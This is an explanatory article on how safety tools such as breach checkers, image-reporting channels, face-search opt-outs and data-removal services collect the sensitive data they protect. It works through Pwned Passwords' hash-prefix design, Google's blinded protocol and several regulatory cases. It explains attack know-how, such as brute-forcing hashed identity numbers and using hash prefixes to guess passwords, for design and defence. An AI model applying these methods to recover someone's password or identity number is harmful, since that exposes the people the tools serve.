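# Safety tools that collect the sensitive data they claim to protect

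## Why protective tools gather the data they protect

Some tools that protect people from leaks, abuse or crime work only if somebody hands over sensitive material. A website that tells people whether a password has leaked needs the password, or something computed from it. A service that stops an intimate photo from spreading needs the photo or a code that stands for it. A company that looks for criminal use of its chatbot needs the conversations. The operator of such a tool therefore holds the same sort of data that the tool is meant to protect.

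These tools fall into three kinds. A self-exposure check tells people whether their own password, account, face or personal data has leaked or is publicly accessible, and it must receive something that identifies the item to search for. A reporting channel for harmful content lets people ask for material to be removed or blocked, such as a nude image posted without the subject's consent, and it must receive the material itself or a code precise enough to recognise copies. Misuse monitoring looks for harmful use of a service through automated or human review, and it must receive a record of how people use the service. For a chatbot, that record consists of users' messages and the model's replies.

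People who check a password or report an image choose to do so, and they are usually the ones who benefit. Monitoring, by contrast, covers all users to find a few offenders. By default, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, creates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API, through which other companies' software calls its models. Most people whose words reach such logs have presumably done nothing wrong, and any protection they get is indirect.

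### What a tool can collect

The operator may receive content (the password, image or conversation itself), derived data (anything computed from the content) or metadata (who asked, when and from where). Derived data is often a hash (a short code, explained below) or a score from a classifier (a program that sorts text or images into categories).

| Tool | Content | Derived data | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
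| Self-exposure check | The password or personal detail | Its hash, or part of the hash | Network address, time of the query |
| Reporting channel | The image | A code computed from the image | Who reported it, and when |
| Misuse monitoring | Prompts and responses | Classifier scores | Account, billing and usage records |

A tool can avoid collecting sensitive content and still collect a good deal of other data. *Auditable Credential-Exposure Checks on FreeBSD Without Sending Full Passwords* (Çapan, 2026) presents a checker that queries Pwned Passwords, a public collection of leaked passwords, without sending the password or its full hash. The service still receives part of the hash, the network address and time of the request, and the name of the software that made it.

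Operators define these categories differently. OpenAI's documentation classes classifier outputs as "metadata derived from that customer content", whereas the table above counts them as derived data. An operator whose privacy policy says it keeps "only metadata", in OpenAI's sense, may therefore be keeping a classifier's assessment of what a named person wrote. A high self-harm score is almost as sensitive as the conversation that produced it.

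A query can reveal sensitive information even when it carries no content. Someone who asks a service whether an intimate photo of them is online tells the operator that such a photo exists, or at least that they fear it does, even if the search finds nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices companies' privacy promises, has dealt with a similar case. According to FTC staff writing in 2024, the online counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses of its visitors and users. Facebook could recover the addresses, and because they came from a counselling service, it allegedly learned who was seeking help for their mental health and used that knowledge to target advertisements.

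### How collected data can hurt the person it concerns

Collecting sensitive data can lead to harm in five ways: a breach, a prying employee, a legal demand, use of the data for another purpose, and a fake tool built to harvest it.

Both outsiders who breach a system and the operator's own employees can view the data it stores. The FTC alleged both kinds of access in a 2023 complaint that the home-camera company Ring settled. It said outsiders had accessed the videos and account profiles of some 55,000 US customers. It also said one worker had spent several months viewing thousands of recordings from cameras that women had placed in bedrooms, bathrooms and other intimate parts of their homes, and had stopped only when a colleague noticed. Ring could not establish how many others had done the same because it had no basic means of tracking who opened which video.

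Public bodies have the problem too. A worker in the children's services department of Herefordshire Council, in England, opened about 490 records in four days and downloaded 94 documents. SC Media's *Council worker sentenced for accessing sensitive family records* (2026) lists medical records, social workers' reports and family assessments among them, all concerning the worker's relatives and acquaintances. In both cases, people relied on an organisation for safety, and a member of its staff had, or could easily get, access to the files, though neither case involves one of the three kinds of tool.

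Legal demands can reach data even when the operator has protected it well from everyone else. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests and 620 requests for non-content data, such as names, email addresses and payment details. Governments therefore asked for non-content data about four times as often as they asked for what people wrote. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives lower figures for the previous six months, with 75 content requests, 224 non-content requests and 10 emergency requests. The company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025, with 20 for non-content data and two for content, and it disclosed data in response to both content requests. These counts cover everything the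 companies store, including chats that users chose to save, so they don't show how many requests reached data kept only for misuse monitoring. Private parties can also request user data for civil lawsuits, and OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for doing so.

Avast is the clearest example of a company using data from a protective tool for another purpose. It sold antivirus software and offered browser extensions that it promised would block tracking. The FTC charged that Avast used these products to collect people's browsing histories, and that its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the histories to more than 100 other companies between 2014 and 2020. Avast claimed it had removed identifying information first, but according to the FTC, the data still contained a unique identifier for each browser and could include every site visited, with exact times. Avast paid $16.5 million to settle, and the FTC's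 final order bans it from selling browsing data for advertising.

Some protective tools are fakes built to collect data. The FBI warned in September 2025 that criminals were imitating the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims report online fraud. Such sites gather names, home addresses, telephone numbers and bank details from people who believe they are reporting a crime. Careful data handling on the genuine site does not protect these people. The FBI's advice is mostly about how to reach the right address, by typing it in directly and avoiding sponsored search results.

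### What hashing hides

Operators often answer such worries by pointing out that they keep only hashes. A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length, such as a password or a whole film, and computes a fixed-length code called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing a single character or pixel gives a hash that doesn't resemble the old one. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, calls this the "avalanche effect" in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to run the computation backwards. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file, without showing it to each other.

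A hash can reveal its input. Ed Felten's *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012), written while Felten was the FTC's chief technologist, shows how, using the nine-digit US Social Security number. An analyst who has the hash of somebody's number can find the number without reversing the hash, by hashing every possible number from 000000000 to 999999999 and looking for the one whose hash matches.

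Trying all *N* possible inputs in this attack takes *N*/*r* seconds on a machine that computes *r* hashes a second. Nine digits allow at most a billion values. In the forum thread *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090*, users of the password-guessing program hashcat reported in early 2025 that a single graphics card computes about 27 billion hashes a second with the common function SHA-256. At that speed, trying every nine-digit number takes about 0.04 seconds. Participants in the thread thought the measurements were rough, but even if the card were several times slower, the search would take less than a second. An attacker who expects to do this often can also hash every number once, index the results, and look up each new hash instantly.

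Many things that protective tools handle are about as guessable as an identity number:

- New York City officials hashed the licence plate numbers in a set of records that they meant to make anonymous. As Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, pointed out, it was trivially easy to hash every valid plate and undo the work.
- At a seminar at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, researchers hashed a volunteer's name and recovered it within a few seconds by running through a directory of Australian names. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), which describes the demonstration, rates the security of plain hashing in this setting as close to zero.
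- Messaging apps use hashes to find out which of a person's contacts have accounts. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* reports a run through all the world's mobile phone numbers in under 150 seconds.

A long random password is much harder to guess. If a program picks 22 characters at random from the 62 letters and digits, there are 62²² possible results, or about 2.7 × 10³⁹. A machine making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²³ years to try them all. That is more than the minimum of 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) equally likely inputs set in *Options for encoding names for data linking*. Equal likelihood matters as much as the number of inputs, because a password that a person made up may be just as long and still appear near the top of an attacker's list of guesses. For that reason, Çapan treats the full hash of a password as something to keep from the checking service.

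Designers can make guessing harder, but each method has limits. They can use a deliberately slow hash function, such as bcrypt. In the hashcat thread, the same graphics card managed only about 255,000 bcrypt hashes a second at a low setting, but at that rate it could still try a billion identity numbers in a little over an hour. Designers can also add a salt, a random string, to each input before hashing. Felten at first recommended salts in the comments under the 2012 article, but the security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that operators normally store the salt beside the hash. A thief who takes both can no longer use a ready-made index but can still guess one person's number at full speed. Felten agreed, and restated the requirement as a secret value, or key, that the operator hashes together with the number and then protects. A keyed hash stops an outsider who has only the hashes, but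 it offers no protection from anyone who can use the key, which in most tools includes the operator and some of its employees.

A hash can do harm even if nobody ever reverses it. The same input always gives the same hash, so the hash is itself an identifier. Nomi, a company the FTC brought a case against in 2015, tracked shoppers by the network identifiers of their phones. It hashed each identifier before storing it, but could still recognise the same phone on every visit.

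Tools that match images generally need a perceptual hash, a short code computed so that similar-looking images get similar codes. It lets a platform recognise a resized copy of a picture, which a cryptographic hash would miss.

### The questions a designer asks

A designer, or anyone judging a finished tool, can work through six questions in order. The order matters because each answer limits what is left to decide. For instance, data that never reaches the operator needs no retention rule. Çapan's password checker is the example because it is simple enough to follow from end to end.

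1. What answer does the user need? Here it is whether to avoid this password. The checker reports a match, no match, or a failed check, so that a network fault never passes for good news. How many times the password has leaked seldom changes what the user should do.

2. What is the least data that yields this answer? The password itself is too much and so is its full hash. The first few characters of the hash are enough. If the input is easy to guess, the designer should count its full hash as equivalent to the input.

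3. Where does the comparison run? The service returns every entry that begins with those characters, and the user's own computer looks for the match, so the service does not learn the result. Downloading the whole collection would do away with the query too, at the price of a large dataset that somebody has to store and keep up to date.

4. What is kept? Çapan's log holds a random event number, the outcome, and the names of the software and the source it consulted. It leaves out even a keyed hash of the password, because anyone who later got hold of the key could use the log to test guesses.

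5. Who can read it? Ring's trouble was partly that any employee or contractor could open customers' videos, and partly that it had no record of who did. A good answer covers both permission and the means of noticing abuse.

6. How can an outsider check? Anyone can read Çapan's script and confirm that only five characters of the hash leave the machine. What the service at the other end writes down is much harder to establish, and the browsing data that Jumpshot sold for six years also changed hands where Avast's customers could not see it.

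## Checking a password or account against leaked data

Pwned Passwords, the service that Çapan's script queries, once required more than five characters. It is part of Have I Been Pwned, a site where people look up which data breaches they appear in. Troy Hunt, the security specialist who runs the site, built the password search so that other websites could stop customers from choosing leaked passwords. Criminals take usernames and passwords leaked from one site and try them on others, an attack called credential stuffing, which works because so many people reuse passwords.

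To check a password against leaked data, a user can send a service the password, its full hash, or only the first few characters of the hash, called a hash prefix. The remaining option is private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

Pwned Passwords opened in August 2017 and accepted both plain passwords and full hashes. Hunt recalls in *I've Just Launched "Pwned Passwords" V2 With Half a Billion Passwords* that a bold notice above the search box told people not to enter any password they actually used. Millions of people visited, and Hunt assumed that many entered real passwords anyway. Submitting a full hash was little safer, because Hunt had made the hashes in the database and could turn any match back into the password. A hash with no match was arguably more sensitive, since it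 represented a password that was still good, and anyone holding the hash could try to guess it.

Hunt shut down both kinds of lookup on 1 June 2018. In *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy by Exclusively Supporting Anonymity*, Hunt (2018) gives privacy as the first reason and says he did not want the responsibility of receiving other people's passwords. Cost was another reason, since the prefix search that replaced the old lookups ran in less than half the time, and Cloudflare, the network company that delivers the service, could answer most requests from stored copies.

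### Looking up the word "password"

Junade Ali, then at Cloudflare, designed the prefix search. For someone whose password is "password", it goes as follows:

1. The user's own computer applies the hash function SHA-1 and gets 40 hexadecimal characters, 5BAA61E4C9B93F3F0682250B6CF8331B7EE68FD8.
2. It sends the first five, 5BAA6.
3. The service returns the other 35 characters of every hash in its collection that begins with 5BAA6. Beside each stands the number of times that password has turned up in leaked data.
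4. The user's computer searches the reply for the rest of its own hash. It finds it, with a count of 52,372,427.

The count comes from a lookup in orthogonal.info's *Check If a Password Was Breached Without Sending It (HIBP k-Anonymity)*. SHA-1 is unsafe for digital signatures because researchers have made two different documents with the same hash. That weakness doesn't matter here because the function only has to sort passwords into groups of roughly equal size.

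Five hexadecimal characters (20 bits) give 16⁵ = 1,048,576 groups. In February 2018 the collection held 501,636,842 passwords, an average of 478 per group. The lookup by orthogonal.info returned 1,977 entries, and because SHA-1 spreads passwords evenly, one group is a fair sample. Multiplying 1,977 by 1,048,576 gives about 2.1 billion passwords, about four times the 2018 total. That roughly fits the growth Hunt has reported. In *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*, he says that 625 million new passwords made the average reply about 50% larger in November 2025. He also reported that the FBI supplied another 46 million a month later. The service's documentation still gives the typical group size as about 800.

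Hunt and Ali call this k-anonymity, a term from the publication of medical and census records. A record is k-anonymous if at least *k* − 1 others look exactly like it. Five characters was a compromise. According to Hunt's *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, four would have made every reply 16 times larger and slowed the service, and six would have made every group 16 times smaller.

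### Response sizes and padding

Encryption hides what a reply contains but not how long it is. Groups differ in size, so someone watching the connection could measure a reply and work out which group it came from. *Pwned Passwords Padding (ft. Lava Lamps and Workers)* (Ali) gives the example of two groups whose replies came to 17,022 and 25,118 bytes. The security researcher Matt Weir had shown the problem with a working analysis, and in March 2020 the service began to offer padding.

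If a client asks for padding, the service mixes fake entries in with the real ones and gives each fake one a count of zero so that the client can ignore it. Originally, the service filled every reply up to 800 entries and then added a random number more, up to 200. The content of the fake entries also had to be random, because Cloudflare compresses replies, and identical entries would shrink to almost nothing and reveal the real length.

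Padding replies to a minimum of 800 lines doesn't hide the size of a group of nearly 2,000. Hunt (2020) noted that the numbers would need to change if the collection doubled, and apparently they have, since orthogonal.info requested padding and received 2,122 lines, including 144 decoys. One reply doesn't show whether the service now pads all groups to a common minimum or adds a random number of decoys to each. If the number is random, an observer who intercepted many replies for the same prefix could estimate the group's true size from the shortest. Padding also remains optional, although Ali announced in 2020 that unpadded replies would eventually be discontinued.

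Hunt considered the practical risk extremely remote, because an eavesdropper could at worst learn the prefix. Whether that is reassuring depends on how useful a prefix is to an attacker.

An application that sends a hash prefix after every keystroke can reveal the whole password. Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation* warns developers against this. The first query covers a single character, and since the roughly 95 characters on a keyboard are spread over a million possible prefixes, the prefix almost certainly identifies it. Each later query adds only one unknown character, so the rest of the password can be worked out the same way. Developers can avoid this by waiting until the user has finished typing before sending a query.

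### What a prefix tells an attacker

In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) measured how much a single prefix helps an attacker. Their attacker is the operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, who runs the service correctly but studies the queries. This attacker knows the username behind a query, has a large collection of leaked passwords, and tries to log in to the person's account on another website. That website locks the account after a number of wrong attempts, so the measure is how many accounts the attacker can open with a fixed number of guesses.

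The team took about 1.32 billion leaked username and password pairs, gave the simulated attacker 99% of them, and drew its victims from the remaining 1%. For some victims, the attacker's data held no password under their username. With 1,000 guesses per account and no prefix, the attacker got into 5.8% of these victims' accounts. With the 20-bit prefix that Pwned Passwords receives, the attacker got into 71.1%. Many websites would never allow 1,000 guesses, but the prefix helped proportionally more when the attacker had only one. A single guess succeeded for 32.9% of these users with the prefix, compared with 0.7% without it.

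The attack works because many of these people, though they had no known leaked password of their own, had chosen one that leaked from someone else's account. Suppose the attacker has a list of a billion passwords, most popular first. With ten guesses and no other information, the best plan is to try the top ten. A hash prefix lets the attacker rule out every password whose hash begins differently, which leaves about a thousand, still in order of popularity. Li and colleagues prove that *q* guesses with the prefix can do at most as well as *q* × 2²⁰ guesses without it, so 1,000 guesses with the prefix can do no better than about a billion without it.

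Popularity is also very uneven within a group. In Hunt's 2020 example, the prefix 21BD1 covered 528 passwords that had appeared 59,087 times in total in leaked data. One of them, "P@ssw0rd", accounted for 52,579 of those appearances. If people who run checks choose passwords as the people in the leaks did, an operator who sees 21BD1 and guesses "P@ssw0rd" will be right 89% of the time.

Ali's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity* warned at the outset that a group may contain one password far more common than the rest. It also points out that about 1.39 × 10⁴² hashes share any given prefix. That number is correct but is very little evidence of safety, because hardly any of those hashes belong to a password that a person would choose. A bigger collection doesn't help either. The average group has grown from 478 entries to nearly 2,000, but the added entries are mostly rare passwords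 that an attacker would try last, and the prefix still eliminates all but about one candidate in a million.

For users with an older password in the attacker's data, knowing the prefix raised the attacker's success rate within 1,000 guesses from 55.7% to 82.9%. The attacker starts with the old passwords and small variations on them, then uses the prefix to choose which to try.

These results assume that the attacker can connect a query with a username, which Li and colleagues call a conservative assumption. When a shop's server checks its customers' new passwords, the operator sees a stream of prefixes from one address and can't easily tell whose they are. But when a browser extension or password manager sends the query directly, the operator sees the user's own network address. Regular checks add to the risk, because if someone checks the same prefix every month and then stops, the password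 behind it has probably just turned up in a leak. The results also come from passwords that had already leaked, most of which people had presumably made up themselves. With a long random password, giving away 20 bits of the hash makes no practical difference.

### Grouping passwords differently

Li and colleagues propose two other ways of forming the groups. One, frequency-smoothing, puts a common password into many groups and a rare one into few. The user's computer picks one of the password's groups at random and requests it. The designer chooses a number of guesses to defend against, say 100, and the scheme places the 100 most common passwords in every group, so seeing which group was requested doesn't help an attacker choose among them. Each remaining password goes into a number of groups proportional to its popularity. If the attacker makes no more than 100 guesses and the designer's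 estimate of popularity is accurate, seeing the query gives the attacker no advantage.

A service can group leaked entries by username alone. The user's computer sends a prefix of the hashed username, and the service returns the entries for all usernames whose hashes start with that prefix. The prefix reveals nothing about the password if usernames and passwords are unrelated.

The table gives the percentage of accounts opened, for users with no known leaked password, and the data each check has to download.

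| What the attacker sees | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No query | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | none |
| 20-bit password prefix (Pwned Passwords) | 32.9 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 32 KB |
| 16-bit prefix of username and password together (Google, early 2019) | 17.9 | 33.4 | 47.3 | 59.7 | 1,066 KB |
| Frequency-smoothed group, set for 100 guesses | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 558 KB |
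| 16-bit username prefix | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1,066 KB |

Frequency-smoothing is more fragile than its row in the table suggests. When the researchers set it for 10 guesses but let the attacker make 1,000, the attacker got into 70.8% of the accounts, practically as many as with an ordinary prefix. The scheme also did worse when the victims came from a website with password rules that the service didn't know about, because its estimates of password popularity were then wrong. Each client must store 8.9 MB of data on how common passwords are. The client also picks a group at random for each check, so repeated checks of one password expose several of its groups, and the attacker can look for passwords those groups share. To prevent this, the researchers propose that each device remember its choice.

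Grouping by username hides the most about the person asking, but it requires a more dangerous database because the operator must store passwords with their usernames. Hunt refuses to do this. In his account of the 2025 batch, he writes that a breach of Have I Been Pwned would be catastrophic if it exposed billions of username and password pairs ready for use.

### Google's protocol and private set intersection

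Google accepted that cost and encrypted the database. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, describe a service that checks username and password pairs, first offered as an extension for the Chrome browser. In the version that groups by username, it works like this:

1. In advance, Google hashes every leaked pair with Argon2, a deliberately slow function set to use 256 MB of memory and about 0.7 seconds of an ordinary processor's time. Call the result *H*. Google converts *H* to a point on an elliptic curve (a mathematical structure in which repeated multiplication is easy to do and very hard to undo) and raises it to a secret power *b*. It files the result, *Hᵇ*, under the first 16 bits of the hashed username.
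2. When somebody logs in to a website, the browser hashes the username and password in the same slow way. It picks a new secret number *a*, and sends *Hᵃ* along with the 16-bit username prefix.
3. Google raises what it received to the power *b*, giving *Hᵃᵇ*. It sends this back with all the stored values in that username group.
4. The browser removes its own secret *a*, which leaves *Hᵇ*, and looks for that value in the list. Google does not learn whether there was a match.

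The two secret exponents can be removed in either order, as an example with small numbers illustrates. It uses ordinary multiplication but keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, with *H* = 3, the browser's secret *a* = 2 and Google's secret *b* = 5. The browser sends 3² = 9. Google computes 9⁵, which leaves 8. In this system, raising to the 6th power undoes squaring, so the browser computes 8⁶ and gets 13. Google's stored value for the same pair is 3⁵, which also leaves 13.

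Masking a value by raising it to a secret power is called blinding, and this form of private set intersection relies on it. Google can't recover *H* from *Hᵃ*, because *a* is random and changes with every request. The browser can't read the other entries in the list, because it doesn't know *b*, and each guess it tests against them requires another request to Google and a slow hash. A thief who stole the database without *b* could do little with it.

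The username prefix saves bandwidth. Google had about 3.36 billion distinct username-password pairs at 29 bytes each, so a reply containing them all would have been about 97 GB. Splitting them into 65,536 groups by prefix reduces the reply to about 1.5 MB. But the prefix also lets Google narrow the username to perhaps 60,000 candidates, based on the paper's estimate of 3.9 billion usernames worldwide. Usernames are easy to list, so Google could hash the known ones ahead of time and see which match the prefix. Google also sees the network address and time of the login, which Thomas and colleagues leave outside their threat model.

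The extension that Google released in February 2019 used a prefix of a hash of the username and password together, to spare users from computing a second slow hash. The team estimated that several hundred thousand username and password pairs in the world would share any given prefix. This is again a count of possibilities, and the table shows that the prefix gave little protection to someone whose username the attacker knew. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged the leak and planned to replace this prefix.

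Google's trial of its extension is the best evidence here that checking logins against leaked data helps people. In four weeks, nearly 670,000 users made 21 million logins, of which 1.5% used a leaked username and password. Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. To measure this, Google had the extension report each warning with the website's domain and, after a password change, the strength of the old and new passwords. The reports carried no user identifier, but they gave Google a version of the result that the protocol was designed to keep on the user's computer.

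### Catching near misses

A check for exact matches passes a password that differs from a leaked one by a single character. When Hunt asked subscribers to verify the 2025 batch, the first to reply recognized two passwords in it, one of which was the other with two exclamation marks added. Criminals know this habit and try variations. *Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that within 1,000 guesses such an attack opens 16% of the accounts that appear in a breach, even where a service checks for exact matches.

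"Might I Get Pwned" proposes an alternative service of the same name, which builds on Google's design with username groups. For every leaked password, the operator also stores likely variants, blinded in the same way. The user's computer can generate variants of the password it is checking and test those too. The service returns "match", "similar" or "none". In a simulation where the attacker knew about the service and adapted to it, using ten variants on each side cut the success of 1,000-guess attacks by 94% compared with exact checking.

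Warning users that their password is similar to a leaked one also makes the leaked passwords easier to extract. An attacker can query the service with guesses and learn from a "similar" result that a guess is close. In a simulation where the operator stored 100 variants of each password, an attacker with 1,000 queries per person recovered the passwords of 2.8 times as many people as with a checker that reports only exact matches. Pal and colleagues propose removing the 10,000 most common passwords and their variants from the database, which reduced the attacker's success below what existing services allow. Users then need a separate warning about those common passwords. Checks took about half a second, and in some configurations the download stayed under 1.43 MB.

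### Prefixes or private set intersection

In 2026 *Pwned Passwords* still checks a password using the first five characters of its hash, and it receives more than 18 billion requests a month, according to Have I Been Pwned. The other large services have moved towards private set intersection. Pal and colleagues reported in 2021 that Google had moved to username prefixes and that Cloudflare was using "Might I Get Pwned" in its web firewall to alert sites to suspicious logins. They also reported that Microsoft's Password Monitor compared encrypted passwords but revealed the whole username to Microsoft.

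Cloudflare considered private set intersection for Pwned Passwords in 2018 but decided against it. Ali gave three reasons: the techniques were new and cryptographers had not reviewed them for long, no major software library included them, and the data exchanged would amount to downloading the entire collection. The first two reasons are now much weaker. A year later, Google's extension used well-tested open-source libraries for both the slow hash and the curve arithmetic. The third reason applies only if the protocol runs over the whole collection at once. Google runs it over one group at a time, so a check needs about a megabyte.

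The strongest reason is that private set intersection over prefix groups would give users of a password-only service no more privacy, while adding computation and complexity. Pwned Passwords has no usernames, so a version with private set intersection would still need a prefix of the password's hash to choose a group, and that prefix is what leaks information about the password. Blinding would hide the operator's list from the user, but anyone can already download that list.

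Frequency-smoothing would help, but Ali said in 2020 that it and username grouping needed more work before they were ready for production. Resource demands may partly explain the delay. Cloudflare can answer over 99.9% of requests from stored copies because there are only about a million different replies. The version of frequency-smoothing that Li and colleagues tested has about a billion groups and needs about 17 times as much data per check.

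Any organisation with a server can avoid the choice by downloading the collection. Hunt says in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI* that many organisations do so. Ali also considered this safer, and recommended the prefix search for services that can't store the whole database. For a website that checks passwords at sign-up, the upkeep seems to be the only good reason not to download it.

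### Looking up an email address

Have I Been Pwned also lets people look up which breaches an email address appears in. This lookup is harder to make private because it has to protect both the person searching and the owner of the address, who may be different people.

Software that uses the direct search sends the whole email address and a key that identifies the paying subscriber. In *HIBP Mega Update*, Hunt says the service doesn't store the addresses but acknowledges that it could technically see them and link them to the subscriber. In 2026 Hunt gave subscribers on the "Pro" and "High RPM" plans access to a prefix search that had been reserved for a few large customers such as Mozilla. This search sends only the first six characters of the address's SHA-1 hash, which sorts addresses into about 16.8 million groups. Hunt's example group held 393 addresses.

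Six characters can be enough to identify an email address if the operator can guess who might be asking. If a query comes from a company with 10,000 employees whose addresses the operator knows, and one of those addresses fits the prefix, the chance that any other does is well under one in a thousand. Hunt's statement that six characters reveal "absolutely nothing useful" about the address is wrong in such cases, though it is closer to the truth than it would be for passwords, because no email address is millions of times more common than the others.

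The prefix spreads the data of the people whose addresses it matches instead of protecting them, because each reply lists the breaches of several hundred strangers beside partial hashes of their addresses. A subscriber with a list of email addresses could hash them and match them to the breach histories. Have I Been Pwned addresses this through its terms, which require subscribers to discard every result except the one they were looking for.

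Even confirming that one address appears in a breach can harm its owner. If the breached site is a dating service for people who want affairs, such as Ashley Madison, a match means the owner probably had an account there, and anyone who knows the address can check. Thomas and colleagues point out that knowing which breaches a person appears in also helps extortionists, who quote the leaked details to make a threat convincing. Keys and rate limits slow down bulk searches, but they don't stop someone from looking up a spouse's address.

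Have I Been Pwned marks some breaches as sensitive and leaves them out of its public search results. An address that appears only in a sensitive breach gets the same result as an address in no breach, which hides the exposure from other people but may falsely reassure the owner. Organisations that prove they control an email domain can see every breach, including sensitive ones, for every address on it. In the documentation's sample reply, a company's administrator can see that one employee's address is in the Ashley Madison data. On the more expensive plans, administrators can also see which websites colleagues were logging in to when malware captured their passwords.

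Services such as Vericlouds, which Li and colleagues mention, email the result to the address being checked, so a stranger who enters someone else's address learns nothing. The operator still learns the address, and if it belongs to a work account, the employer may also be able to open the mailbox and read the result.

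## Checking whether a face, an identity number or personal facts are exposed

A hash prefix matches many passwords and doesn't identify the user, but a photo of a face or a Social Security number identifies its owner even before the operator looks anything up. Hashing gives little protection here. There are so few possible identity numbers that the operator could recover one from its hash by trying them all. Two photos of the same face have unrelated cryptographic hashes because their pixels differ, so the operator has to compare faces approximately, which requires the photo or measurements taken from it. The results are also less certain than those of a password check, which looks for an exact match. A face search can return a lookalike, and a name search can return a stranger's record.

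### The Equifax lookup page

In September 2017 the American credit-reporting agency Equifax announced that hackers had accessed the personal details of as many as 143 million people. To check whether they were affected, people had to enter their last name and the last six digits of their Social Security number on a website Equifax had set up (Fortune, 2017).

In Social Security numbers issued before 2011, the first three digits depend on the state where the holder applied. Anyone who has the other six digits and knows where the person grew up therefore has few values left to try, such as two for someone from Vermont.

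Equifax already had the full numbers, so it could newly record only who was worried, when, and from which network address. Imitators were probably the greater danger, because people who have learned to type six digits into such a page may well type them into a copy. PCWorld remarked that the genuine page itself looked like a fraud site, with a bare design, a web address different from Equifax's own and phishing warnings in some browsers.

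They got a poor answer in return. The journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2017) entered a made-up surname with six real digits and got the same reply as before, to come back on 13 September. Tom's Guide's *Equifax Breach* later warned that the site might give inconsistent results.

Asking for fewer digits would not have solved the problem. With 143 million victims, about 143 share any given six digits, and the surname usually singles out one of them. With four digits, about 14,300 victims would match, and if one person in a thousand has the surname, about 14 of them would have it too. Practically everyone with that name would then get a "yes", whether or not they were victims.

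Equifax could have avoided asking for any personal data on the page. Krebs on Security noted that the company offered free credit monitoring to everyone, whatever their lookup result. TechRadar's *Equifax data breach* reports that Equifax also mailed notices to some of the people affected, who didn't have to disclose anything to receive them. Mailing letters to 143 million people would have been slow and expensive, but a public statement that most American adults should assume they were affected would have cost very little. The later settlement site asked for the same six digits, as News 96.5 reported. That request made more sense, because the result determined whether someone could file a claim.

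### Searching for a face and opting out

PimEyes is a website where a user uploads a photo of a face and gets back pictures from around the web that appear to show the same person. Software of this kind turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and counts two faces as the same if their templates are similar enough. Loosening the threshold for a match finds more old and blurred photos of the right person, but also more photos of other people.

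A person who wants to be removed from PimEyes' search results must send the company a photo and an identity document. The Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2024), a prosecutor's office in Illinois, found an instruction in the fine print of the privacy policy to hide the applicant's name and everything else on the document except the picture, and urged residents to follow it.

Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?* reposts a journalist's account in which the chief executive says PimEyes doesn't keep what people submit to opt out. If so, it is hard to see how an opt-out could last. To recognise someone who has opted out in a new photo, the site must compare the face with something it has kept, most likely a template. Otherwise the opt-out covers only the pictures already in the index. The journalist's confirmation email warned that the request might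 need repeating with more photos, which fits either explanation.

Some privacy experts in that account thought PimEyes probably did need a photo and proof of identity.

A stranger could remove someone else's face from the results, but few people would object. The greater risk is that a stalker can search with a photo of someone else. In a 2025 letter, Senator Blackburn's office asked PimEyes what it does to ensure that people search only for themselves, if it requires them to verify their identity to opt out. The office also wrote that one paid plan alerts the user whenever a new photo of the face appears. PimEyes could instead let people tick the results they want hidden, using the photo they had already uploaded to search. They would have to return when new pictures appeared, but they would not have to submit an identity document.

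Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces, has no public search. According to FacePrivacy AI, a company blog, people therefore can't point to the images they want removed and have to send a reference photo. An anonymous guide on theluckystrike says Clearview also requires a full legal name, an email address and proof of identity. If that list is right, Clearview asks for more than it needs, since a photo is enough to find a face and an email address is enough for a reply. Clearview may want the identity document to confirm that the applicant lives in a state that gives a legal right to deletion, but a copy showing only the picture and the state would be enough. Applicants have some reason to withhold the rest, because FacePrivacy AI reports that Clearview kept its Australian data after Australia ruled in 2021 that its scraping was unlawful.

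### Data-removal services

People-search sites publish names, addresses, phone numbers and relatives, mostly without asking the people listed. A data-removal service finds a customer's entries and requests their deletion. The service generally needs past addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and a date of birth to distinguish the customer from others with the same name, and it has to pass some of this on to the sites. It can end up with a more accurate profile of the customer than any of the sites had.

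Onerep offers removal from almost 200 people-search sites. Krebs on Security's *CEO of Data Privacy Company Onerep.com Founded Dozens of People-Search Firms* (2024) reported that its founder, Dimitri Shelest, had launched dozens of people-search services himself. According to Krebs on Security, Onerep also said it had made inroads among police departments, whose officers have good reason to hide their addresses. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had built its paid Monitor Plus service on Onerep about a month before the Krebs report, according to TechRadar's *Mozilla ditches privacy partner over conflict of interest*.

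Shelest admitted to still owning a stake in Nuwber, a people-search site, and argued that this background had given Onerep the best technology in its field. Mozilla said it would move away from Onerep because of the chief executive's outside interests, but told Krebs on Security that customer data "was never at risk". None of these reports says that Onerep passed customers' details to a people-search site. The conflict of interest is still serious, because people-search sites make money from the kind of current, confirmed details that customers give to a removal service.

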